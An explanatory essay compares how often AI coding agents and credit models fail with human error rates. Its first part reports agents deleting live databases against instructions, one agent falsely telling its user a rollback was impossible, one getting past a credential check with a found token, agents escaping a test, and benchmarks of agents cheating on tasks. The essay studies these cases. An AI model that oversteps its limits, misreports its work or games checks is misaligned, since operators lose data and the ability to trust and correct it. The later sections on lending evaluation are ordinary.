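In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

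The second case is a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. It happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, according to a Financial Times report cited in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon has called the outage "user error".

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes how the agent, the coding tool Cursor running a Claude model, was working on a practice copy of the system when a credential didn't match. It looked for a way around this and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token allowed any action, including deletion, and the agent used it on an old interface with no safety check, run by the hosting company Railway. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted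 too. Railway restored everything in about an hour from its own separate backups.

### Counting the incidents

One public collection of agent incidents is about 80 times as large as another. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's website, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 complaints gathered from public posts. An AI model labelled 622 of these as destructive actions. The website hasn't verified the complaints, and about 41% of them involved no real damage.

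Both numbers depend heavily on who reports. Anthropic's own documents about its models supplied 21 of METR's 44 cases, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

It isn't always clear what to count. The PocketOS agent broke a rule against running destructive commands without being asked, but by its own account it assumed the deletion would affect only the practice system. It's debatable whether the agent broke the rule deliberately, and its explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board, so the episode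 could count as one incident or roughly 1,200.

The data on people is worse. A programmer who deletes the wrong files may tell a manager or nobody, while a user whose agent deletes files can complain on the product's public bug tracker, which is one of the website's sources.

### Counting the opportunities

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a count of the opportunities for an incident to happen. The 622 destructive actions would amount to about one in 16,000 working sessions if they came from 10 million sessions, but one in 16 million if they came from 10 billion. Neither collection gives the number of sessions, and no company publishes how often its agents, or its employees, could have deleted something important.

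The comparison also depends on the unit. Suppose an agent and a person each delete a live database once per million commands, but the agent runs 200 commands an hour and the person runs 20. The agent will delete one every 5,000 hours and the person one every 50,000, so the agent's hourly rate is ten times as high. If the agent also finishes ten times as much work per hour, their rates per finished task are the same. Finished tasks seem the best unit for a company that has a fixed amount of work to get done.

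The comparison should also match people and agents by access. Companies often restrict who can change live systems, so a count of all working hours would include many in which a person couldn't have caused such damage. For agents, a record of intended permissions may not show their real access. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working on a practice system, but its real access came from a token it found by searching.

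A company could use its own logs to count the opportunities for these actions. But if it found no failures in n opportunities, the 3/n rule would let it conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which limits what one company's record can show about failures this rare.

### Assigning blame when a person supervises

In the Amazon case, people allowed an agent to make the changes, so the incident could count as either a human failure or an agent failure. Suppose a company has 20 outages in a year, of which 8 follow 1,000 changes that people made alone and 12 follow 1,000 changes that an agent made with an engineer's approval. If the company holds engineers responsible for everything they approve, it counts all 20 outages as human failures, but if it holds whoever made the change responsible, it counts 8 as human failures and 12 as agent failures.

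"User error" may fairly describe what happened at Amazon, but it doesn't rule out a mistake by Kiro. Amazon also has an interest in where the blame falls, because it sells Kiro. Nolan describes a later series of Amazon outages, for which an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. According to CNBC, that reference was removed before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that the incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

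Most cases have several causes. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his website's live database when a setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat the real system as safe to delete. He blamed himself for relying on the agent too much and removing the checks that should have stopped it. At PocketOS, the agent acted on a guess, its token allowed too much, the interface lacked a check, and the backups were in the wrong place. A person who acted on the same guess would have done the same damage, so a fair comparison would test people on the same badly protected system.

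For many decisions, a company doesn't need to assign blame. It can compare work done with an agent to work done without one, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did for radiologists. The invented company had 12 outages per 1,000 changes with the agent and 8 without it, a rate ratio of 1.5. If the two sets of changes were equally risky, the company needs this ratio to decide whether to use the agent, but the ratio doesn't show whether to retrain the engineers or replace the agent.

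### What tests of cheating measure

Tests avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how many times each agent had the opportunity to misbehave. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata mentions a file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the mention is allowed, but opening the file counts as cheating, even if the agent admits it afterwards.

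The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematics, business documents and board games. For nine of them, the score is the share of attempts or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth measures how far a model shifts a forecast towards what the user wants to hear. The overall score is the average of the ten, weighted equally. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%.

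Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Results for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, which resembles the database incidents, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

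Three models have published scores on both tests:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than the other two on both tests, but which of the other two did worse depends on the test. Claude's CheatBench score depends on the choice of tasks. It tried to cheat in 62% of the mathematics attempts but never in five other categories, and without mathematics its average would be 5.6%. Its Gray Swan result is also subject to chance, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for it.

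Neither test provides a human baseline. Phan and colleagues report no human participants, and Gray Swan's results list only AI models. Some of the CheatBench tasks would make little sense for people. In one, the agent must find the two prime factors of a number of about 16 digits within an hour, without using code. Hardly anyone could do that by hand, so a person would probably give up, and the result would be little evidence of how honest they are.

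### Why these are not rates for ordinary work

The share of ordinary tasks in which an agent cheats depends on two things:

rate at work = share of tasks with an opportunity to cheat × share of those opportunities that the agent takes

Suppose an agent takes half of its opportunities to cheat. It would cheat on 0.05% of its tasks if one task in 1,000 offered an opportunity, and on 5% if one in ten did. CheatBench estimates only the share of opportunities that agents take, and it does so under unusual pressure. In several of its tasks, honest work can't succeed. For example, the program that checks the jigsaw-counting task rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted false answer. At work, an honest attempt often succeeds, so the agent has less reason to cheat.

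Agents also differ in how many opportunities they find. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and used fewer of those they found. A more capable agent could therefore cheat more at work even if it were no more willing to. People, too, might cheat less than an agent only because they miss opportunities, for example by never looking at the data attached to a photograph.

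Small changes to a scenario can greatly change the result. In a separate chess test that Phan and colleagues repeated, GPT-6 Astra used a forbidden chess program in 90% of games when the instructions mentioned beating the best chess algorithms, but in 15% when they mentioned playing "other players" instead. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the CheatBench tasks cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 33% of agents cheated when their team's record of earlier work was empty, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

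So any of these percentages could be right for some workplace and badly wrong for another. This is especially true of scenarios that researchers have refined until something goes wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated workplaces to find serious failures. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and warn that a low rate may only mean they hadn't found the version most likely to make that model fail.

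A low cheating rate can also mean that some cheating went undetected. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by NIST, a US government agency, found it in 0.3% of logs. Part of the gap arises because the 37.1% counts only successful attempts. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so about 15% of all attempts were passes by cheating, which is still around 50 times NIST's figure. The models and conditions differed, but NIST also says that its detection tool may have missed cases.

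### The nearest evidence about people

Surveys of companies that run data centres or online services often attribute a large share of outages to operator error. That share is not a failure rate, because it also depends on how often other things fail. Suppose operators cause 60 of a company's 100 outages and faulty equipment causes the other 40. If better equipment cuts those 40 to 20, the operators' share rises from 60% to 75%, even though they make as many mistakes as before. The surveys would become useful as a baseline if they also recorded how many changes people made to live systems, but they would still mix minor slips with the kind of act that worries people about agents, such as ignoring an order to change nothing.

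Reports on insider incidents, in which employees leak, steal or destroy their employer's data, come closer to deliberate overreach. But they cover only the incidents that companies discovered, and employees who steal data usually try to hide it. They also rarely give the number of employees who had the necessary access and did nothing wrong. Someone who sells customer records wants money, while the PocketOS agent was apparently trying to finish its task, so a low rate of theft among staff would be a poor guide to how often they take dangerous shortcuts.

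In experiments on dishonesty, researchers know how many people had the chance to lie. In a typical one, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied, but not which ones. Abeler and colleagues (2019) combined 90 such studies and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying, which for an ordinary die means an average report of about 4.1. Gerlach and colleagues (2019) combined 565 experiments using four different tasks and found that dishonesty varied with the situation and was more common in laboratories than in the field, so there is no single human rate of cheating, just as there is no single rate for agents.

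Rolling a die for a few cents is very different from administering a database, but behaviour in the task does predict fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). That correlation doesn't let us treat the laboratory percentage as a rate of misconduct at work.

Köbis and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to directly comparing people with AI models. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, and the researchers then gave these instructions to 975 people and to AI models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and three other models 98%. People were far more likely than the models to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned more by complying.

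This is good evidence that people resisted dishonest orders more than those four models did. However, newer models replaced those four long ago, and the experiment tested a different failure from the one in the database incidents. The models in the experiment obeyed orders they should have refused, whereas the agents at Replit and PocketOS did things their instructions forbade. A system could improve on one of these failures while getting worse on the other.

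In the same study, the human baseline depended on whether people delegated the task. When participants reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full honesty. Some of the misconduct in agents' work may therefore start with people who ask for results and prefer not to know how the agent gets them.

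### Giving people and agents the same scenarios

Researchers could get a better baseline by hiring programmers and giving them the same scenarios as the agents. Each programmer would work in an isolated copy of a company's systems, with the same tools, instructions and time limit. One scenario could follow the PocketOS case, with a credential that doesn't work, a powerful token in an unrelated file and a rule against destructive commands. Another could use the shared storage from Gray Swan's test. Most sessions should contain no trap, so participants don't spend the whole time looking for one.

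The researchers would record whether each participant found the opportunity, took it and reported it. They would have to observe what people and models do instead of asking what they would do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated on 86% of a set of impossible coding tasks.

If 10% of people and 5% of agent runs ended in a harmful action, the study would need about 430 human sessions and 430 agent runs, each with a trap, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can run a model again with no memory of the last attempt, but a person who has spotted one trap will expect another, so each human session would need a different programmer. At two hours each and the $150 an hour that METR once paid its developers, the programmers would cost about $130,000, before paying for any sessions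 without a trap. A large AI company could afford this, but a few hundred sessions would be too few to measure rare actions, such as accidental deletions that happen once in 100,000 tasks.

The main ethical problem is deception. Programmers may be careless with a system they know is fake, but if they are led to believe it is real, they may think they have just destroyed a company's data. An ethics committee might accept a study whose participants agree in advance that part of its purpose will be hidden and get a full explanation immediately afterwards. The researchers would also have to keep the results from employers and clients, since someone could lose their job over a record of cheating. Agents may also suspect a test, but in CheatBench, those that voiced this suspicion cheated more often than the rest (74.6% vs. 62.3%).

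Protecting participants also removes one reason people are careful. An employee who ignores a freeze on changes may be fired, and a freelancer may lose a client. Without that threat, the study would probably overstate how often people do harm at work, which would make the agents look better by comparison. The automated setting could have the same effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another person.

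Hosting companies might be able to get a rougher figure from real work, because they receive every command to delete a database. Customers who delete one by mistake usually ask for it back, so the share of deletions followed by an urgent request to restore the data could serve as a sign of error, much as reverts do for code. Comparing agents with people would require logs that show which of them sent each command. Agents now often use a person's credentials, as one did at PocketOS, so their mistakes can be logged as human ones.

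## Can a credit model be shown to make fewer mistakes than a loan officer?

A lender can show that a credit model makes fewer bad loans than its loan officers by dividing applications between them at random. In one large randomized trial of car loans, the model's loans defaulted 6.8% less often. Lenders can rarely settle the question from ordinary records, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail, where if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether they would have come back for the hearing.

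### What the lender's records leave open

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. An officer approves 600 of them, and 60 default, a rate of 10%. The lender then runs a model on the same applications. It would also approve 600 people, but only 450 of them are people the officer approved. Of those 450, 27 defaulted. The other 150 never got a loan, and the model's default rate depends on what they would have done:

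| Share of the 150 who would default | Model's total defaults | Model's default rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 4.5% |
| 6%, the same as the other 450 | 36 | 6% |
| 22% | 60 | 10% |
| 30% | 72 | 12% |
| All | 177 | 29.5% |

The officer approved 150 people whom the model would have turned down, and 33 of them defaulted. The model beats the officer only if fewer than 33 of the 150 people it would approve in their place default.

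Both the officer and the model approved the 450 people, so their 6% default rate reflects both decisions. Comparing it with the officer's 10% doesn't show that the model alone would reduce the default rate by 40%. The lender could achieve the 6% rate by letting the model veto the officer's approvals, but it would make 150 fewer loans.

More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, which would still run from 4.5% to 29.5% with a million applicants in the same proportions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that the uncertainty depends on how many of the model's approvals the officer rejected. Here the officer rejected a quarter of them, so the range is 25 percentage points wide. If the officer had rejected only 15, the range would be 2.5 points wide, but the model and the officer would then be approving almost the same loans.

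### Estimating what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. The simplest method is to find approved borrowers whose applications resemble those of the rejected applicants and assume that both groups would default equally often. If 12% of the borrowers who resemble the 150 rejected applicants defaulted, the estimate is 18 defaults, which gives the model a rate of 7.5%, clearly lower than the loan officer's.

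This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts are equally likely to default (*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, 2019). The assumption fails if the officer saw something that isn't in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who turn down applicants with a court judgment against them, even when the scoring model would approve them. If the 150 would default at 24% instead of 12%, the model's rate is 10.5%, which is higher than the officer's.

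A method called parcelling allows for this. It sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk, and the lender assumes how much riskier they are than approved borrowers in the same band. In the example, the model has 54 defaults if rejected applicants are assumed to be one and a half times as risky, and 63 if they are assumed to be twice as risky. The officer had 60, so the lender's assumption determines which of the two has fewer defaults.

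Some lenders can buy credit-bureau data on rejected applicants. If an applicant later borrowed elsewhere, the lender can use that repayment record instead of guessing the outcome. But the other loan may have had a different size or interest rate, and people whom every lender rejected still have no repayment record.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, on real micro-loans, including a set that the lender had approved at random. They found that it had only modest potential to improve scoring models. A better estimate of how a model would perform on all applicants was more useful, and using that estimate to choose the approval rate raised profit by about 8%. This is a good reason for a lender to adopt their method, but the estimate still depends on prior beliefs about the rejected applicants, so it can't be used to prove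 that a model makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer.

Newer theory hasn't solved the problem. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may give only a range of answers when the decision-maker has information that isn't in the records. An exact answer requires that the records capture everything relevant to the decision and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

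### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some officers approve more people than others. Suppose a lender randomly gives 100 applicants each to a strict officer and a lenient one. The strict officer approves 60, and 6 default. The lenient officer approves 80, and 10 default. Contraction then works like this:

1. Take the lenient officer's 80 borrowers, whose outcomes are all known.
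2. Rank them by the model's prediction of their risk.
3. Remove the 20 riskiest, which leaves 60, the number the strict officer approved. Suppose 6 of the 20 had defaulted.
4. Count the defaults among the remaining 60. There are 4, compared with the strict officer's 6.

The model's default rate is 6.7% and the strict officer's is 10%. With samples this small, the difference could easily be luck. If these were the true rates, a study would need about 1,100 loans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

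The method needs random assignment, because otherwise the strict officer might have had worse applicants. Some lenders assign applications randomly, including the one Wang (2014) studied. The method also can't test approval rates above the lenient officer's 80%, so it can't show whether a model could safely lend to more people.

A less obvious weakness is that the lenient officer has already turned down 20 people, and the model benefits from that judgement. Suppose the model, choosing from all 100 applicants, would have approved 5 of those 20, along with 55 of the officer's borrowers, of whom 3 defaulted. We don't know whether the 5 would have repaid, so the model's total could be anything from 3 to 8 defaults, which could be better or worse than the strict officer's 6. Contraction works best when the lenient officer rejects only people whom any sensible model would also reject.

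*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of officers as a natural experiment, since getting a lenient officer raises a person's chance of a loan without changing the kind of borrower they are. The paper also describes an earlier shortcut that counts applicants as bad risks if several decision-makers consistently reject them. This assumes the decision-makers are right about those applicants, which is what the test is supposed to check.

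Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), whose work D'Amour explains, use the records of two randomly assigned groups to narrow the range without guessing. In the first example, 423 of the model's 600 choices got a loan from the officer and repaid it. Suppose a second officer gets another 1,000 applicants and approves 480 of the 600 that the model would choose from that group, and 70 of those 480 default. Apart from chance, the two groups are alike, so at least 70 of the model's choices would default in either group and at least 423 would repay. The model would therefore have between 70 and 177 defaults, which is more than the first officer's 60 even at the low end.

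### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can also get the missing outcomes by lending to some of the people it would normally reject. It needs to do this only for applicants on whom the officer and the model disagree, which limits the number of risky loans.

Suppose the lender approves a random 50 of the 150 people whom only the model would accept, and 8 of them default. That is 16%, below the break-even rate of 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 29%. If the true rate is 16%, the lender would need about 350 such loans to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 22%, and about 56 of them would default. A company that makes small loans might accept those losses, but a mortgage bank probably wouldn't. The defaults would also damage the borrowers' credit records. Kozodoi and colleagues could find only a few earlier studies with data from loans approved at random.

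### A trial with 2 million car-loan applications

The best evidence comes from *Rise of the Machines: The Impact of Automated Underwriting* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which is unrelated to the insurance institute's similarly titled study of Waymo. In 2013, a large US car lender introduced software that could replace its underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly sent half of its applications to the software and half to the underwriters. According to the researchers' 2021 slides, the total was about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

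Loans made by people defaulted about 23.5% of the time, since many of the borrowers had poor credit. The default rate for loans made by the software was 1.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.4). Most of the loans had not reached the end of their original term, but among the 18,899 that had, the gap was similar, at 1.7 points. The software's loans were also 10.2% more profitable, partly because their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

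Random assignment gives both sides similar applicants, so their default rates can be compared without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But both sides must lend about as much, because an underwriter can lower the default rate just by approving fewer people. Here the software accounted for 50.4% of the loans, according to a preliminary 2020 draft.

However, dealers offered each loan to several lenders, so a loan ended up in the data only if this lender approved it and its offer won. The trial therefore compares more than decisions to approve or reject. The software and the underwriters could have rejected different numbers of people and still made equal numbers of loans. Sasha Indarte (2021), a finance professor who discussed the paper at a conference, also wanted data on rejected applicants to check that the two groups were similar at the start.

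Part of the underwriters' failure rate came from how the lender paid them. Indarte notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for risky borrowers, and underwriters approved many risky loans just below that line. Among loans at the line, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'. A lender might prevent some of those defaults by keeping its underwriters and changing how it pays them.

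Pay probably doesn't explain all of the difference between people and software. They did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and people did worse as loans became more complex. But complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, as Indarte points out, so the trial doesn't cleanly separate poor judgement from poor incentives. She also asks whether software would do worse with small-business loans, where an officer may learn things about the borrower that don't appear on any form.

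### Automated lending during the pandemic

The car-loan trial took place in a stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using about 180,000 loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Neither company assigned applications randomly, but both used automation more often above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their default rates can show the effect of automation.

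Khoei found no clear difference for the period before the pandemic, but for the period afterwards, automated loans were an estimated 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. The estimate calls for caution because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The method divides the difference in default rates between the two sides of the cutoff by the share of borrowers for whom the cutoff changed who made the decision. That share was less than a tenth, so a difference of about one point became an estimate of 14. Dividing by such a small share would magnify any other small difference between the two sides in the same way.

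A broader comparison gives a more believable figure. Three-year default rates rose 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that relied entirely on automation than at lenders that also used people. Khoei attributes this to underwriters reacting to the news by lending less and for shorter periods, while lenders could not retrain their models until they had new repayment data. The gap later narrowed, presumably because lenders retrained the models. A model's advantage measured in 2019 would have been a poor guide to its performance in 2020.

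### Good borrowers who don't get a loan

A default rate covers only loans that were made, so it misses the mistake of rejecting someone who would have repaid. Nobody can count these wrongful rejections directly, but a randomised trial can show whether the model or the loan officer makes more of them.

Suppose an officer and a model each get 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The officer approves 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The model approves 700, of whom 620 repay and 80 default. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay, so the model must have wrongly rejected about 80 fewer of them. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many people either one wrongly rejected. This is a simple case of another result by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

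The model has the higher default rate here, 11.4% compared with the officer's 10%. But it makes 80 more good loans as well as 20 more bad ones, so it is the better choice if a wrongful rejection is more than a quarter as bad as a default. If the lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a good loan, the extra loans cost it $20,000 and it would prefer the officer. The 80 extra people who got a loan and repaid it would presumably prefer the model. D'Amour notes that defaults mostly hurt the lender while wrongful rejections mostly hurt the applicant, so lenders and applicants can disagree about which side makes fewer serious mistakes even when they accept the same figures.

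The calculation also assumes that whether people repay doesn't depend on who approved them. In the car-loan trial, the software charged higher interest, and some people can afford a loan at one rate but not at a higher one. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows that a rejected applicant may have no outcome at all, not even a hidden one. That seems the better description when the loan's terms haven't been set.

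### Unequal treatment

A model that leads to fewer defaults could still treat some groups worse than others. Comparing approval rates may not reveal this, because a lender can approve two groups at the same rate and still make more mistakes about one of them. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and all 100 borrowers repay. If 55 people in the first group and 80 in the second would have repaid, the lender has wrongly rejected 5 people from the first group and 30 from the second, but its records would show the same approval and repayment rates for both.

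Interest rates are easier to compare. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied US mortgages, including loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-sponsored companies take on the risk of default for a fee based on facts such as the borrower's credit score, so lenders have little reason to cover defaults by charging different rates to borrowers with the same risk profile. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. The gap on these mortgages was about the same at online lenders as at other lenders, but online lenders had a smaller gap on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. So automation reduced unequal pricing in part of the market at most.

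The evidence on approvals is less certain, because a study of approvals has to account for everything the lender knew about an applicant's risk. In a 2019 version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. They found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, used confidential data that included credit scores and the recommendations of government underwriting software that doesn't use race. Observable risk explained most of the racial difference in rejections, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. They concluded that risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of that gap. If they are right, human discretion causes less of the racial difference in approvals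 than earlier studies suggested, and replacing it with software would reduce that difference by less.

Newer AI models can bring the problem back. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked language models to act as loan officers and gave them applicants identical except for a label of "Black" or "white". The models recommended higher interest rates for the Black applicants, mainly at credit scores below 650, and were less confident about approving them. The test was deliberately simple, and a real lender wouldn't normally put an applicant's race in the prompt.

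Tests like this need no repayment data, and researchers can repeat them on a model thousands of times. A loan officer who has already decided on an application can't judge it afresh with one fact changed. Researchers could instead send matched applications to different officers, which would give a human baseline for this kind of failure but would cost much more.

### Few officers still decide alone

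Comparing a new model with an unaided loan officer may no longer be useful to most lenders. According to Wang, lenders have widely used statistical scores to set loan terms since at least the early 1990s. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* found that automated scoring raised one car-finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. A lender that adopted scoring decades ago is usually choosing between a new model and its old one.

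When people still make lending decisions, they often get the difficult cases. Khoei describes the usual process for US car loans, in which software approves the clearly good applications, rejects the clearly bad ones and passes the rest to an analyst. If the analyst's loans default at 8% and the software's at 3%, the analyst may still be the better judge, because the software handled the easy cases. Lenders also differ in how much they use analysts. Capital One and Ford Credit rely almost entirely on automation, Nissan's finance arm decides more than half of its loans manually, and Fifth Third Bank was the only lender in Khoei's data to use people alone.

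For many lenders, then, the useful comparison is between a model alone and a model with an officer who can overrule it. Wang's study makes this comparison, since its loan officers had credit scores as well as references, notes and photographs. Jansen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Costello and others (2020) in which human discretion slightly improved on a model's recommendations. A model can therefore outperform officers working alone and still do better with an officer's help.

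### What EU and US law requires

Neither EU nor US law requires a lender to show that its credit model makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their developers must manage risks, test the systems against measures set in advance, state their accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

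The AI Act also requires training data to be sufficiently representative, which is hard to meet when a model is trained only on people the lender has already approved. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that testing a model on such borrowers overstates its performance, so a lender could in good faith report an accuracy figure that is too high for all applicants.

EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, people generally have the right to ask for human intervention. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. From November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

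In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection. To count as statistically sound under the act's main regulation, a scoring system must be based on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. Systems that don't qualify face tighter limits on how they use an applicant's age. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to check a model's predictions against real outcomes and other models. Neither the regulation nor the guidance calls for comparing a model with the lender's staff.

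Regulators have also examined whether a lending rule harms one group more than others when a fairer alternative, usually another model or a different cutoff, would serve the lender equally well. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop this test from its rules.

European law gives a rejected applicant access to a human reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the model. A lender could collect some of that evidence by randomly choosing which reviewers see the model's recommendation. A person would still make every decision, and the trial would show whether the recommendation leads to fewer defaults and fewer wrongful rejections.

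## What can be claimed when there is no human baseline?

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though he also said "It really depends how you measure it". (To hallucinate is to make something up and present it as true.) Nobody could check his claim, because nobody had measured how often people do the same. Without a human baseline, a developer can't show that its system fails less often than people, but it can still show how often the system fails, whether a new version is better than the last, and what would limit the damage from a failure.

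### Amodei's evidence

Zeff (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans*, a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana, that Amodei's claim was hard to verify because most hallucination tests compare models only with each other. Amodei argued more broadly that mistakes don't rule out intelligence, since broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make them. That argument doesn't depend on failure rates, but showing that models hallucinate less than humans requires measuring the rate for both.

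Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei also cited studies in which Claude models answered verifiable questions more accurately than people, and mentions internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes. The article names no study and gives no scores. It says he made these remarks at the VivaTech fair in Paris, which is doubtful because the article appeared on May 26 and a photo caption in Nolan's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (2025) suggests that the fair took place in June. The studies may well exist, but they can't support the claim until someone publishes them.

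Even a good quiz result could be misleading. Suppose a person and a model get the same 1,000 questions. The person answers 600, gets 60 of them wrong, and admits to not knowing the other 400. The model answers 980 and gets 78 wrong. The model gives more correct answers (902 against 540) and a smaller share of its answers are false (8% against 10%), but it also makes more false statements (78 against 60). Whether it hallucinates less than the person depends on whether errors are divided by questions answered or questions asked.

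A proper test would give the model and the people the same questions, the same access to sources and the same freedom to decline. It would have to use people whose work the model might do, and the graders shouldn't know who wrote which answer. They should also record how easily a reader would spot each error, because Amodei added that models hallucinate "in more surprising ways". That same month, a lawyer for Anthropic had to apologise in court for a citation in which Claude got names and titles wrong.

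Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* comes fairly close to such a test. It compared four AI tools with people at summarising local government transcripts. One tool used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched at the event where Amodei spoke. All four did worse than people at producing accurate long summaries, although people took three to four hours per summary and the tools took about a minute. ChatGPT-4o got less than 1% of its facts wrong, so missing facts may explain much of its shortfall. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but the test shows that a specific version of the claim is easy to check and can turn out to be wrong.

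### The Reuters rule

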